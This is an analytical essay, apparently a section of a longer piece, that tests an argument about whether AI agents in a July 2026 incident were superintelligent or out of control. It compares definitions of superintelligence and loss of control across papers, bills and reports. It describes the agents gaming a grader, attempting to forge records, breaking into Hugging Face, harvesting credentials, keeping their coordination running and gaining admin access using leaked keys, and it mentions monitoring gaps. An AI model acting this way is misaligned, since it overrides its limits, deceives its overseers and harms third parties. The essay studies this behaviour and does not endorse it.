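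Even if the essay is right about agency, premise 1 doesn't follow. A system without goals of its own can still pursue something other than what people assigned to it, just as a thermostat with a faulty sensor will hold a room at a temperature nobody chose. Human responsibility doesn't depend on the theory either, since a dog has wants of its own and its owner is still to blame for leaving the gate open.

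### Success as the goal

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks an AI can do what it was told and still be misaligned. He takes his argument from the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*. A model trained only to predict text mostly imitates people, so critics of the older warnings concluded that language models had no goals that could go wrong. But companies wanted agents that could finish long tasks, so they added training that rewards success at things like coding, hacking and games. Alexander thinks this training instils goals at several levels: to succeed at the task at hand, to repeat the kinds of action that brought success before, and to gain capabilities that make success more likely in general.

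When he wrote this in July, he assumed that OpenAI's prompt had not forbidden the hack. The instructions in fact ruled out every route but one, so his case is stronger than he knew, and he no longer needs to concede that the AI was only doing what it was told.

The later reports contain evidence for each level. When agents tried to fool the checker, they were pursuing the task at hand. Evidence for the repetition of past successes comes from a training task OpenAI describes, in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. In July, some agents also stopped reasoning about their own tasks and gathered access and credentials that might be useful to the group, which fits the third level. The link to training is still uncertain, because OpenAI says only that rewarding such behavior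 may have contributed, and outside investigators did not examine the training.

When a model does what training has already rewarded, it is also hard to tell whether it is pursuing a goal or following habits. Højmark and colleagues tested for this by changing what models believed about their grader. They trained models on invented documents describing a grader whose preferences conflicted with those of users or developers, then measured how often the models followed each. Partly trained versions of OpenAI's o3, which had not had safety training, often followed the grader's supposed preferences.

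OpenAI accidentally ran a rough version of this experiment in July. Its agents had a false belief about the grader that guided their behavior for days. Respect for the instructions could explain why they held back flags they had computed, but it can't explain why they tried to forge their records, which is useful only to an agent trying to pass a check. The expected score therefore explains more about the July agents than the other three meanings of "the assigned goal" do, although it doesn't explain why some gave up their own chances in order to help others.

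### What premise 1 can claim

A defender of premise 1 could say that the goal people gave the agents consists of the tendencies that training had rewarded. On that reading the premise is probably true, but it would also be true of almost anything a trained model does, including things that horrify its developers. It would therefore not distinguish the July agents from an out-of-control system, or from a superintelligence, if people made one by training.

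Nobody has so far shown that the July agents had a goal unrelated to their tasks, and their conduct can be explained without one. However, investigators did not study how the same models would behave in other circumstances. Still, the agents did not pursue the task as people had assigned it. They broke a limit that was part of the task, usually knowingly, and some of them took up goals from other agents.

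## What superintelligence means, and whether an assigned goal rules it out

According to premise 3, a superintelligence would set its own goals and people could not shut it down. This may be a definition of the word or a prediction about how such a machine would behave. We can check a definition against others that people have proposed, but a prediction needs an argument about how intelligence works. Commentators tend not to distinguish the two. The National, for example, argued that OpenAI's systems did not show "runaway intelligence" because they had behaved as people designed them to. That follows only if a machine that behaves as designed can't be a runaway intelligence.

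### What the definitions require

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) traces the idea of superintelligence to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design a better one, and so on until human intelligence was far behind. He called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition makes sense only if an ultraintelligent machine could be docile.

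The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word "superintelligence" with his 2014 book of that name. He defines it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He leaves open how it would be built and whether it would be conscious. It could think much as a person does but far faster, consist of many lesser minds working together, or be qualitatively smarter than a person. An intellect can meet this definition even if someone else assigned its goal.

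Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates AI systems' performance and autonomy on separate scales. The performance scale compares a system with skilled adults. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A system can reach a level in one field or across a wide range of tasks, and a superintelligence is superhuman across a wide range. The autonomy scale runs from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts alone. More capable systems make more autonomy possible, but people can choose to grant less, so under this framework they could use a superintelligence purely as a tool.

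In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and calls for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The second condition makes sense only if the definition of superintelligence does not rule out human control. A draft bill on data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) quotes the call and names the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the call's supporters.

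American legislators have come closer to premise 3. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, requires a superintelligence to meet three conditions, or be easy to modify so that it does: it can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, it can match or exceed people in most fields, and it may be able to change itself "in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight". The last condition concerns control, but people may still be able to stop a system that could plausibly circumvent their control. The bill contradicts premise 3 on goals, because every superintelligence in its sense has goals that people defined. It treats superintelligence as a kind of artificial intelligence, which it defines as technology that works towards "a given set of human-defined objectives".

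A year later, Bernie Sanders and the congressman Greg Casar left control out of their definition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their proposal, counts a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. By the time they unveiled the bill on 23 September 2026, they had tightened the first test to require that a system exceed people "across most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The second test concerns what a system could do to people, whoever sets its goals. Casar warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI", which includes systems pursuing goals that humans assigned.

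The two lawmakers' bill would ban "subverting shutdown commands" as a dangerous ability, in addition to banning superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A new federal agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which would work only if people could still destroy one. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

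| Definition | Ability required | Origin of its goals | Whether people can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | Far beyond the cleverest person in every intellectual activity | Not mentioned | Left open |
| Bostrom (2014) | Far beyond people in virtually all fields | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Morris and colleagues (2023) | Better than everybody across a wide range of tasks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; autonomy has its own scale |
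| *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) | Significantly beyond all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Not mentioned | Treated as something science might achieve |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's U.S. Senate bill (2025) | At least human level in most fields | People define its objectives | It could plausibly get round human control |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, as unveiled (2026) | Beyond people in most fields, or able to destroy or disempower humanity | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

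None of these definitions requires a superintelligence to choose its own goals or to be impossible to stop. Premise 3 is therefore not true by definition, unless its supporters define "superintelligence" differently.

In September, President Trump told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, Common Dreams reports. Under that usage, the term covers any AI system, including both the July agents and a spam filter, so official usage may soon be no help in defining superintelligence.

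### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Bostrom's book also sorts superintelligences by how people would use them. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world, possibly for a very long time.

A superintelligence need not set its own goals, and the genie is an example. Suppose someone asks a genie for a fusion reactor and it builds one by methods no engineer can follow. It would be odd to deny that the genie is very intelligent just because the reactor was somebody else's idea. Even a sovereign could get its mandate from people.

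Bostrom doesn't think a genie would be safe. He considers the advantage of being able to tell it to stop if something went wrong largely illusory, because the order works only if the genie is still disposed to obey new orders. If carrying out its current command has become its final goal, it will ignore them. So even if we knew that a machine was working on a task people had given it, we wouldn't know whether they could stop it.

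Nobody has built a genie, and someone could still defend premise 3 as a prediction. Müller and Cannon accept part of that prediction. They agree that a superintelligent AI "would be out of human control", because it is hard to control something more intelligent than oneself. If they are right, people's ability to stop the July agents is some evidence that the agents weren't superintelligent.

The fact that the agents stopped would be better evidence about their ability if they had tried to keep going and failed. Hugging Face locked out the last attackers, which shows that those agents could not keep their access, but most of the others had already stopped for unknown reasons. A system that doesn't try to resist being shut down looks much the same from outside as one that can't, so we learn little about ability from an unopposed shutdown.

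### Capability and stoppability

Because ability and ease of stopping vary separately, there are four combinations. The two in the bottom row are hypothetical.

| | People can readily stop it | People cannot readily stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **Low or narrow ability** | A chess engine on a laptop | The Morris worm of 1988 |
| **Far beyond people in nearly every field** | A genie that obeys an order to stop | The paperclip maximiser |

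Before staying on a machine, Robert Tappan Morris's worm checked whether another copy was already running there. Morris realised that administrators could protect a machine by faking a "yes", so he programmed the worm to stay anyway one time in seven. This defeated the defence, but it also let copies pile up until machines became very slow, which Morris hadn't intended. A friend of Morris's anonymously posted instructions for stopping the worm, but the overloaded network delayed the message.

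If we judged superintelligence by how hard a system is to switch off, the worm would rank above the chess engine, because its copies were spread across computers with many different owners.

The July agents belong in the top row, since nobody has shown that they surpassed people in nearly every field, but they fit neither column well. They ran on OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI could have ended any run it knew was misbehaving. But the company noticed too late, and ending the runs would not have undone everything. 80,000 Hours, which ranks losing control of AI as the world's most pressing problem, reports in *'Warning shots' for AI* that agents in a separate test found keys that the earlier agents had left in a shared cache. These agents had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but they used the keys to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters, which finally set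 off the company's alarm.

### Whether general intelligence must question its orders

A more serious argument for premise 3 starts from what general intelligence is. Archer and Suhendra make it in their essay on why AIs are not "going rogue", and it can be laid out as follows:

1. A chess engine can play better than any person without ever questioning its goal, because its programmers fixed the goal in advance and every position it meets is a legal one.
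2. General intelligence is competence in an open world, where situations arise that nobody planned for.
3. Plans often fail in an open world, so a competent agent has to judge whether a failure is a technical obstacle to a sound plan or a sign that the plan makes no sense.
4. Questioning a command is therefore part of pursuing a goal in the real world, and engineers can't leave it out as if it were an optional extra.
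5. A system that carries out a command however absurd it has become can't do this.
6. So that system isn't truly general, and an all-powerful general intelligence that ruins the world by taking an order literally is a contradiction.

Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Suhendra call language models "plot extenders". They say a model can only continue a story from within and can't detect that the story has stopped making sense, and that tools or a robot body alone would not change this. On this view, the July agents' fixation on their tasks is evidence that their intelligence was not fully general. If so, line 4 follows, because a superintelligence would have to be general.

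Müller and Cannon reached a similar position five years earlier, while examining the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction. They reconstruct it from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal (one an agent pursues for its own sake). Müller and Cannon think each premise is true if read charitably, but that the two use "intelligence" in different senses. The first requires a greater degree of human-like general intelligence, while the second requires "instrumental" intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

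Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. A general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose one battle to win the war. They then consider a chess computer, imagined by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, that has orders to maximise its performance. It works out that more computing power, a secure electricity supply and its own survival would help, and might conclude that killing everyone is the safest course. To reach that conclusion it has to look beyond the chessboard, as a general would, and Müller and Cannon ask why it would then look no further.

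Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who fear such a machine assume that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." Müller and Cannon consider this distinction arbitrary. In their view, a machine with intelligence broad enough to threaten humanity could also question its goal.

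Even if all of this is right, it does not establish premise 3. An agent that can question a goal will not necessarily reject it. A doctor can consider a patient's request, decide that it is reasonable and carry it out, and the goal still came from the patient. A superintelligence might likewise examine the task people gave it and keep it. So an assigned goal counts against general intelligence only when the goal, or the way the agent pursues it, is plainly absurd. Archer and Suhendra's argument depends on that condition, which is missing from premise 3.

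The July record doesn't fit step 5 well either. Many agents concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution, which is the kind of judgement step 3 requires. They also looked well beyond the program in front of them, to the scorer, other agents and other companies' systems. Some recognised that they were breaking the limits of the task. They questioned the plan and carried on with a worse one, but the essay's argument depends on their being unable to question it.

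An agent may also have an ability it doesn't use. Archer and Suhendra acknowledge that people often carry out other people's plans without thinking, but count them as generally intelligent because they can step back, which we know because they sometimes do. A few of the July agents sometimes stepped back too, and OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack to be persistent. In the company's later tests, a different set-up with instructions to stay within bounds made break-ins far rarer. Archer and Suhendra could fairly reply that obeying one more instruction isn't the same as questioning anything. But if behavior depends so heavily on training and set-up, the July runs are a poor measure of what the models were able to do.

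*Levels of AGI* gives the essay some support, because it counts knowing when to ask a person for clarification among the abilities that a general system needs. The July agents had good reason to ask, since many of their tasks were impossible, but none of them alerted anyone. This may be a failure of judgement as well as of obedience, and it is reasonable to count it against them when assessing how general they were. But it would also count against them if they had chosen the task themselves.

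### Understanding an objection and being moved by it

The usual reply to Archer and Suhendra is the orthogonality thesis itself, which Bostrom named and defended in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning. A machine that is extremely good at this might know exactly why people think it absurd to turn the world into paperclips, and even that the person who gave the order never wanted that. But these facts would change its behavior only if it cared about them.

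Stuart Armstrong, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, defended the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) by working out what denying it would imply. If no highly intelligent agent could have a certain goal, such as making paperclips, then no society could ever build an efficient paperclip-making intelligence, even if it badly wanted one and spent a million years on the project. No training could produce one either. Armstrong finds it hard to see what would make this impossible.

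For example, if an oracle can identify which action would lead to the most paperclips, someone can connect it to a machine that carries out its recommendations. The combined system pursues paperclips with all of the oracle's intelligence. An opponent of the thesis would have to argue that such an oracle is impossible, or that it could not answer questions of this kind. Today's agents, which join a model to a harness, have a similar structure.

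People also understand objections without being moved by them. A good defence lawyer may put the prosecution's case better than the prosecutor. A fraudster may know exactly how much his victims will suffer and use that knowledge to choose them. So a defender of the orthogonality thesis can accept that the Go machine could have all the thoughts Müller and Cannon say it lacks. For example, it could understand that people consider fair play more honourable than bribery, and use that knowledge to decide whom to bribe.

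Müller and Cannon expected this reply and discuss it as a possible repair to the argument. They present the issue as an old dispute in ethics. David Hume held that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, while Immanuel Kant held that better insight into what is right brings better motivation to do it. Bostrom thinks Hume's view can support the orthogonality thesis, but that the thesis doesn't depend on it. He argues that even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully grasped them, a machine could be superb at instrumental reasoning without being able to fully grasp those facts.

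But this defence makes it harder to call the machine superintelligent. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains. People can reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result, and Müller and Cannon would expect a superior intellect to be able to do so too. If it can't, it is worse than people at something important. The dispute depends on what counts as doing well in ethics. A machine that writes better moral philosophy than any person but never acts on it excels at ethics if producing good answers is enough, but not if real moral knowledge has to affect conduct, as Kant thought. Philosophers haven't settled this question, and Bostrom didn't write his definition to settle it.

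Müller and Cannon's other objections to the repair are less convincing. They point out that an AI with moral insight might lack motivation altogether, then ask whether a superintelligence without motivation is possible and whether it would be dangerous. But an agent can lack moral motivation and still be strongly motivated to pursue something else, as the paperclip maximiser is. They also consider saving the thesis by assuming that no goal is better than any other, and object that calling human extinction a "risk" would then express only the speaker's own ethics. Most people who worry about extinction could accept that, since they need only agree that it would be bad for them.

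Another criticism is that the thesis shows only what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses writers on AI risk of a "switcheroo": they defend the modest claim that an intelligent machine could have almost any goal, then write as if they had shown that hostile goals are likely. That is a fair complaint about arguments for a coming disaster, but it doesn't help premise 3, which says that every superintelligence would set its own goals. If that is a claim about what superintelligence must be, a single possible exception refutes it. Someone could still make the weaker prediction that the superintelligences companies actually build will probably reject the goals people give them. The orthogonality thesis neither refutes nor supports that prediction.

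None of these critics concludes that AI is harmless. Archer and Suhendra say that AI still poses risks. Müller and Cannon warn that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly. They also say that they may be wrong about the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and that the stakes justify more work on it.

### How capable the July agents were

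Whether the July agents were superintelligent depends on how well they performed and in how many fields. They were clearly strong at hacking, but even there, the published accounts don't compare them with the best human teams. The accounts show that the agents could do serious damage, which takes much less skill than outperforming everybody.

The July agents should also be judged as a group, because Bostrom allows for a superintelligence made up of many lesser minds, and together they could do things that one agent working alone could not. To qualify, though, a group would have to far outperform existing human organisations across many fields, and this one had trouble with basic coordination. It also spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. The agents had little chance to test whether the check was real, which partly excuses this, but a collective superintelligence seems unlikely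 to have put so much effort into an assumption it could not confirm.

There is also some evidence of how one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, performed outside hacking. It analysed the transcripts for the outside investigators far faster than they could have, but it left out data and made some things up. Careful human researchers avoid such errors much of the time, so a system that makes them doesn't greatly exceed the best people at research, though it can still be extremely useful.

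Less is known about the deactivated research model, which outsiders can't test in other fields. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so its abilities were probably not vastly broader, though differences in training can matter a lot.

Line 4 is therefore very probably true by the definitions of Good, Bostrom, Morris and colleagues, and the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It is less clearly true under the summary of Sanders and Casar's bill, which requires a system only to match people across a "broad range" of tasks. Some models could arguably meet that definition already, depending on which tasks count and which people the models have to match. This may be one reason why the later wording, which requires a system to exceed people in most fields, is better.

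OpenAI's claims about a newer model also stop short of superintelligence. On 3 September, the company released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). AGI is a much lower standard than outperforming everybody at nearly all intellectual tasks. Brockman also has an interest in making the product sound impressive.

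Models will keep improving, and 80,000 Hours says that companies have already trained systems far more capable than the July agents. Anyone who relies on premise 3 would have to deny that a system is superintelligent as long as it accepts tasks from people, even if it outperformed everyone at everything. Measuring performance across many fields could show when a system had become superintelligent.

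## What counts as loss of control

According to premise 5, people lose control of a system only when they can no longer stop it. The July agents eventually stopped, so if the premise is right, nobody lost control of them. But specialists define "loss of control" so differently that they disagree about whether it has ever happened.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, tracks reported loss-of-control incidents. According to Hindustan Times, it counted as many as 10.5 a day in March 2026 and 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August. In June, however, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Signals in the Noise* that nobody had confirmed a real-world case of loss of control. They recommended the centre's method, which is to search conversations that users have published for signs of scheming, deception and similar behaviour. But they regard such behaviour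 as a precursor to loss of control, whereas the centre counts it as an incident.

Other industries don't use "loss of control" consistently either, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found when they looked for a definition to borrow. American road-safety regulators use the phrase when a car leaves its driver's intended path. By that standard, a driver who skids on ice and recovers a second later has lost control, although the car can still be stopped. In aviation, the phrase can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path. It can also mean that a remote pilot can't command a drone, which is the only one of these uses that resembles Premise 5.

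### The rival definitions

The Gladstone Action Plan, a set of policy proposals from 2024, has the definition closest to premise 5. It describes a future AI so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact" (as quoted by Stix and colleagues).

The International AI Safety Report, a review of research led by Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control slightly more broadly. Its 2025 edition describes AI systems that operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) changed the second half to require that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) quotes and adopts the new wording.

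Premise 5 is false under the 2026 wording. Suppose an AI system had spread through the computers that run a country's electricity grid, and engineers could remove it only by shutting down the grid for weeks. Under the 2025 wording, they arguably wouldn't have lost control, because they would know how to regain it. Under the 2026 wording they would have, because regaining it would be ruinously expensive, even though they could still stop the system. A sceptic could repair the premise by requiring that people be able to stop the system at a bearable cost.

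*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the older phrase about having no clear path back, and covers both AI systems that actively undermine control and people who passively give it up. In the passive case, the off switch may still work. Bollinger and colleagues describe how this could happen: as agents prove useful, operators check their work less carefully, lose track of what they have done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. Gruetzemacher adds the case of societies that depend on AI so heavily that they can't collectively decide to turn it off. It is unclear whether people in that position "can" stop the system, because nobody will press the button even though any of them could.

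The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, covers people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted by Barrett and colleagues), even if the loss isn't permanent. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, uses a similar test of whether people can reliably direct, constrain or stop a system.

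Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill sets a much lower bar. Its definition, quoted by Stix and colleagues, covers any system that breaks its operators' rules, goes beyond the scope they intended or pursues goals they did not intend. The last item is a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". If only that item requires harm, a customer-service bot that offers an unauthorised discount counts as a loss of control. The word "otherwise" suggests that the drafters meant every item to involve harm, but the wording is ambiguous.

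*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) says developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behavior. Steering is the more useful part of this definition, because it is doubtful that control requires prediction. The programmers of a chess engine can't predict its moves, but nobody thinks they have lost control of it. Developers can't reliably predict what a language model will write either, so if control required prediction, they would never have had control of the model.

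A few definitions of loss of control include serious harm. A report on emergency preparedness by the research organisation RAND, which Stix and colleagues also quote, requires that human oversight fail to constrain an AI adequately and that this lead to "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". Barrett and colleagues explain that safety engineers usually separate loss of control from harm, because losing control puts a system in a hazardous state that may or may not lead to harm. For example, a plane that has left its flight path is out of control even if it then lands safely.

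None of these definitions requires the AI to intend the loss. The Code of Practice lists deception and resistance to changes in goals among other possible sources of the risk. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* uses "unintentional" to describe a loss that people did not intend.

| Definition | Must the loss last? | Must the harm be severe? | What people can't do |
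|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone Action Plan (2024) | Implied | Not stated | Contain the system's effects by any means |
| International AI Safety Report (2025) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | There is no clear way back | No | Control the system |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | The way back is extremely costly or impossible | No, though the cost of recovery may be | Control the system |
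| RAND | No | At least potentially catastrophic | Constrain the system adequately |
| EU Code of Practice | No | No | Reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | No | No | Reliably direct, constrain or stop the system |
| *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* | No | No | Reliably predict or steer the system |
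| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | No | Unclear | Keep the system to its rules, scope or goals |

California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report, according to Stix and colleagues. Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that companies must disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. This threshold determines which incidents companies must report to the state, but it doesn't define loss of control.

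### Whether failing to direct a system is enough

The European and UN definitions both depend on how we read the word "or". One reading of the UN panel's definition is that people lose control only when they can't direct a system, can't constrain it and can't stop it, which is stricter than premise 5. A looser reading is that any one of these failures is enough. Premise 5 is then false, because people who can still stop a system may be unable to direct it.

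The looser reading fits the Code of Practice better, because the Code tells developers which risks to look for. A developer who could shut a model down but no longer modify it would have a serious problem, and it would be odd if the Code let the developer ignore it. The UN panel's purpose is also to warn. But neither text is explicit, so anyone who cites them against premise 5 is relying on an interpretation.

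The word "reliably" also matters, because people may stop a system once through luck, or because it did not resist, without being able to count on stopping it again. The UN panel warns that the end of the July incident is no assurance that people can reliably keep agents under control today.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) traces much of this confusion to writers on the subject often not explaining what control is. Being able to control something is different from controlling it. For several days in July, OpenAI was able to end the agents' runs but did not know it had a reason to. If control is an ability, the company kept it throughout, but if it is an activity, nobody was controlling the agents at the time.

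### Three grades of loss

Stix and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, try to get round the dispute by treating loss of control as a matter of degree. They rate events on two scales. Severity covers how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence covers how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They plotted 12 scenarios from earlier writing on these scales and divided them into three grades:

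- A **deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. Its economic cost stays below the threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies use for a national-level event.
- A **bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- A **strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible. The example is human extinction.

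Stix and colleagues say the boundaries between the grades are not meant to be exact. They hope the grades will help governments recognise early warnings without "crying wolf" over minor events.

The grades have weaknesses as a definition. Stix and colleagues used economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence, so the two scales are less independent than they appear. It's unclear how to grade a harmless program that nobody could ever delete, which would be extremely persistent but do little economic damage. Stix and colleagues also left out the gradual disempowerment of humanity because it is so uncertain, although a world in which people survive but permanently lose power to machines is one of the outcomes that worry researchers most.

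The grades measure what happened more than how much control people had. Booth points out that the immediate consequences in July were limited, but that similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm. The event would then have received a higher grade, even if the agents had been no harder to control. Grading by consequences is reasonable for planning an emergency response, but it doesn't help decide whether people had control in July.

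### Adversarial and accidental loss

Gruetzemacher divides loss of control by its cause. In an adversarial loss, an AI system tries to undermine human control. In an accidental loss, control fails because of how systems are arranged, for example when many agents interact too fast for people to oversee them or begin to coordinate in ways nobody planned.

Accidental and adversarial losses of control call for different responses. For accidental losses, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market crashes, because disconnecting the systems should end the trouble. An adversarial AI adapts to whatever people do, so the response has to escalate, from closer monitoring to cutting off networks and, in the worst case, shutting down power. People then have to eliminate the threat before restoring anything, since the AI may have hidden copies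 of itself.

The July incident would fall outside this scheme, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly, but it is a useful test of the division. The agents resembled the accidental type because they coordinated without any human plan and nobody has shown that they wanted to escape human control in general. They also behaved like adversaries in some ways. According to Booth, Hugging Face said that the agents moved the infrastructure coordinating the attack from one online service to another to keep it running. OpenAI erased the message board that connected them, but agents soon replaced it. Gruetzemacher accepts that the types can overlap, and agents that treat safeguards as obstacles to a task may often belong to both.

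### Control as a feedback loop

Safety engineers describe control differently, and Barrett and colleagues apply their approach to AI. The engineers model a system as a loop with four parts. A controller decides what should happen, an actuator carries out the decision, the controlled process responds, and a sensor reports the result to the controller. The engineers also set safety constraints, which are limits the process must stay within. Control is lost if the process leaves these limits, even if every component worked as designed.

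*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists four ways such a loop can fail, and at least three of them occurred in the July incident.

**The sensor fails.** The controller makes a bad decision because its information is wrong or late. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company closely monitors agents on its internal coding platform, but models under evaluation run on a separate system that the company doesn't monitor by default.

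**The controller fails.** It receives correct information but makes a bad decision. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, which suggests that the company had some of the information it needed but did not act on it.

**The actuator fails.** The controller makes the right decision, but something prevents it from being carried out. An example is the broken stop button that premise 5 brings to mind. There is little sign of this failure in July, although Hugging Face had no actuator for the agents themselves and could only close its own systems to them.

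**The process receives an order, but the order has no effect.** In July, many agents acknowledged the limit in their instructions and then exceeded it.

Premise 5 therefore covers only part of the loop. If the sensor fails, nobody will press the stop button, even if the button works.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they worked out their version of the model for a simple loop and have not fully extended it to systems of many agents, such as the group in July. They also consider it an open question whether the approach would work for a superintelligence. The model counts any breach of a safety constraint, however brief, as a loss of control, so by this standard people lose control often.

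### July 2026 under each definition

| Standard | Did people lose control of the agents? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 5 | No, if "stop" means ending the runs eventually. Yes, for a time, if it means stopping them before they do harm | OpenAI could end the runs, but did not notice the attack until it was over |
| Gladstone Action Plan | No | Ordinary measures contained the agents |
| International AI Safety Report (2025) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | No | There was a clear way back: end the runs and shut out the intruders |
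| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | Regaining control was not extremely costly |
| RAND | Arguable | Oversight failed to constrain the agents, but the consequences were limited, and people disagree about how bad they could have been |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if one failure is enough. Probably not, if all three are necessary | OpenAI failed to direct the agents reliably but could shut them down |
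| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | The same | OpenAI failed to direct or constrain the agents reliably but could stop them |
| *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* | Yes | OpenAI's instructions did not reliably steer the agents |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Yes, unless every item requires harm to humanity | The agents broke rules and went beyond the scope of their tasks |
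| Stix and colleagues | To the lowest degree, a deviation | The harm was limited and people contained it |
| Gruetzemacher | No | The scheme covers only catastrophic cases |
| Barrett and colleagues | Yes | The agents left the limits that OpenAI had set for them |

The same events count as loss of control under some definitions but not others. The definitions that exclude them generally require a lasting loss or a catastrophe, while the rest require only that people fail to keep a system within limits.

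The first row reveals a problem in the six-line argument, which seems strong only if "shut down" in premise 2 has a less demanding meaning than "stop" in premise 5. Line 6 follows only if the two terms mean the same thing. If both mean ending the runs eventually, premise 2 is true, but premise 5 implies that a company keeps control of agents that spend days inside somebody else's network, as long as it can turn them off afterwards. If both mean halting the agents in time, premise 5 is much more plausible, but premise 2 is doubtful.

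### Russell's claim

At the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit in November, Stuart Russell said, "We are already seeing significant loss of control events happening," and warned that such events could easily spread from cyberspace to financial markets. As an example, he said the July agents broke into Hugging Face, then "came back and took control of a large part of OpenAI as well".

Russell was talking about control of OpenAI's computers, while line 6 is about control of the agents. A company loses control of a computer whenever an intruder gains administrator rights over it, whether or not the intruder is an AI. But the company may still be able to regain control by switching the computer off, which would also stop an intruder running on it. So Russell's example can be accurate even if OpenAI never lost the ability to stop the agents.

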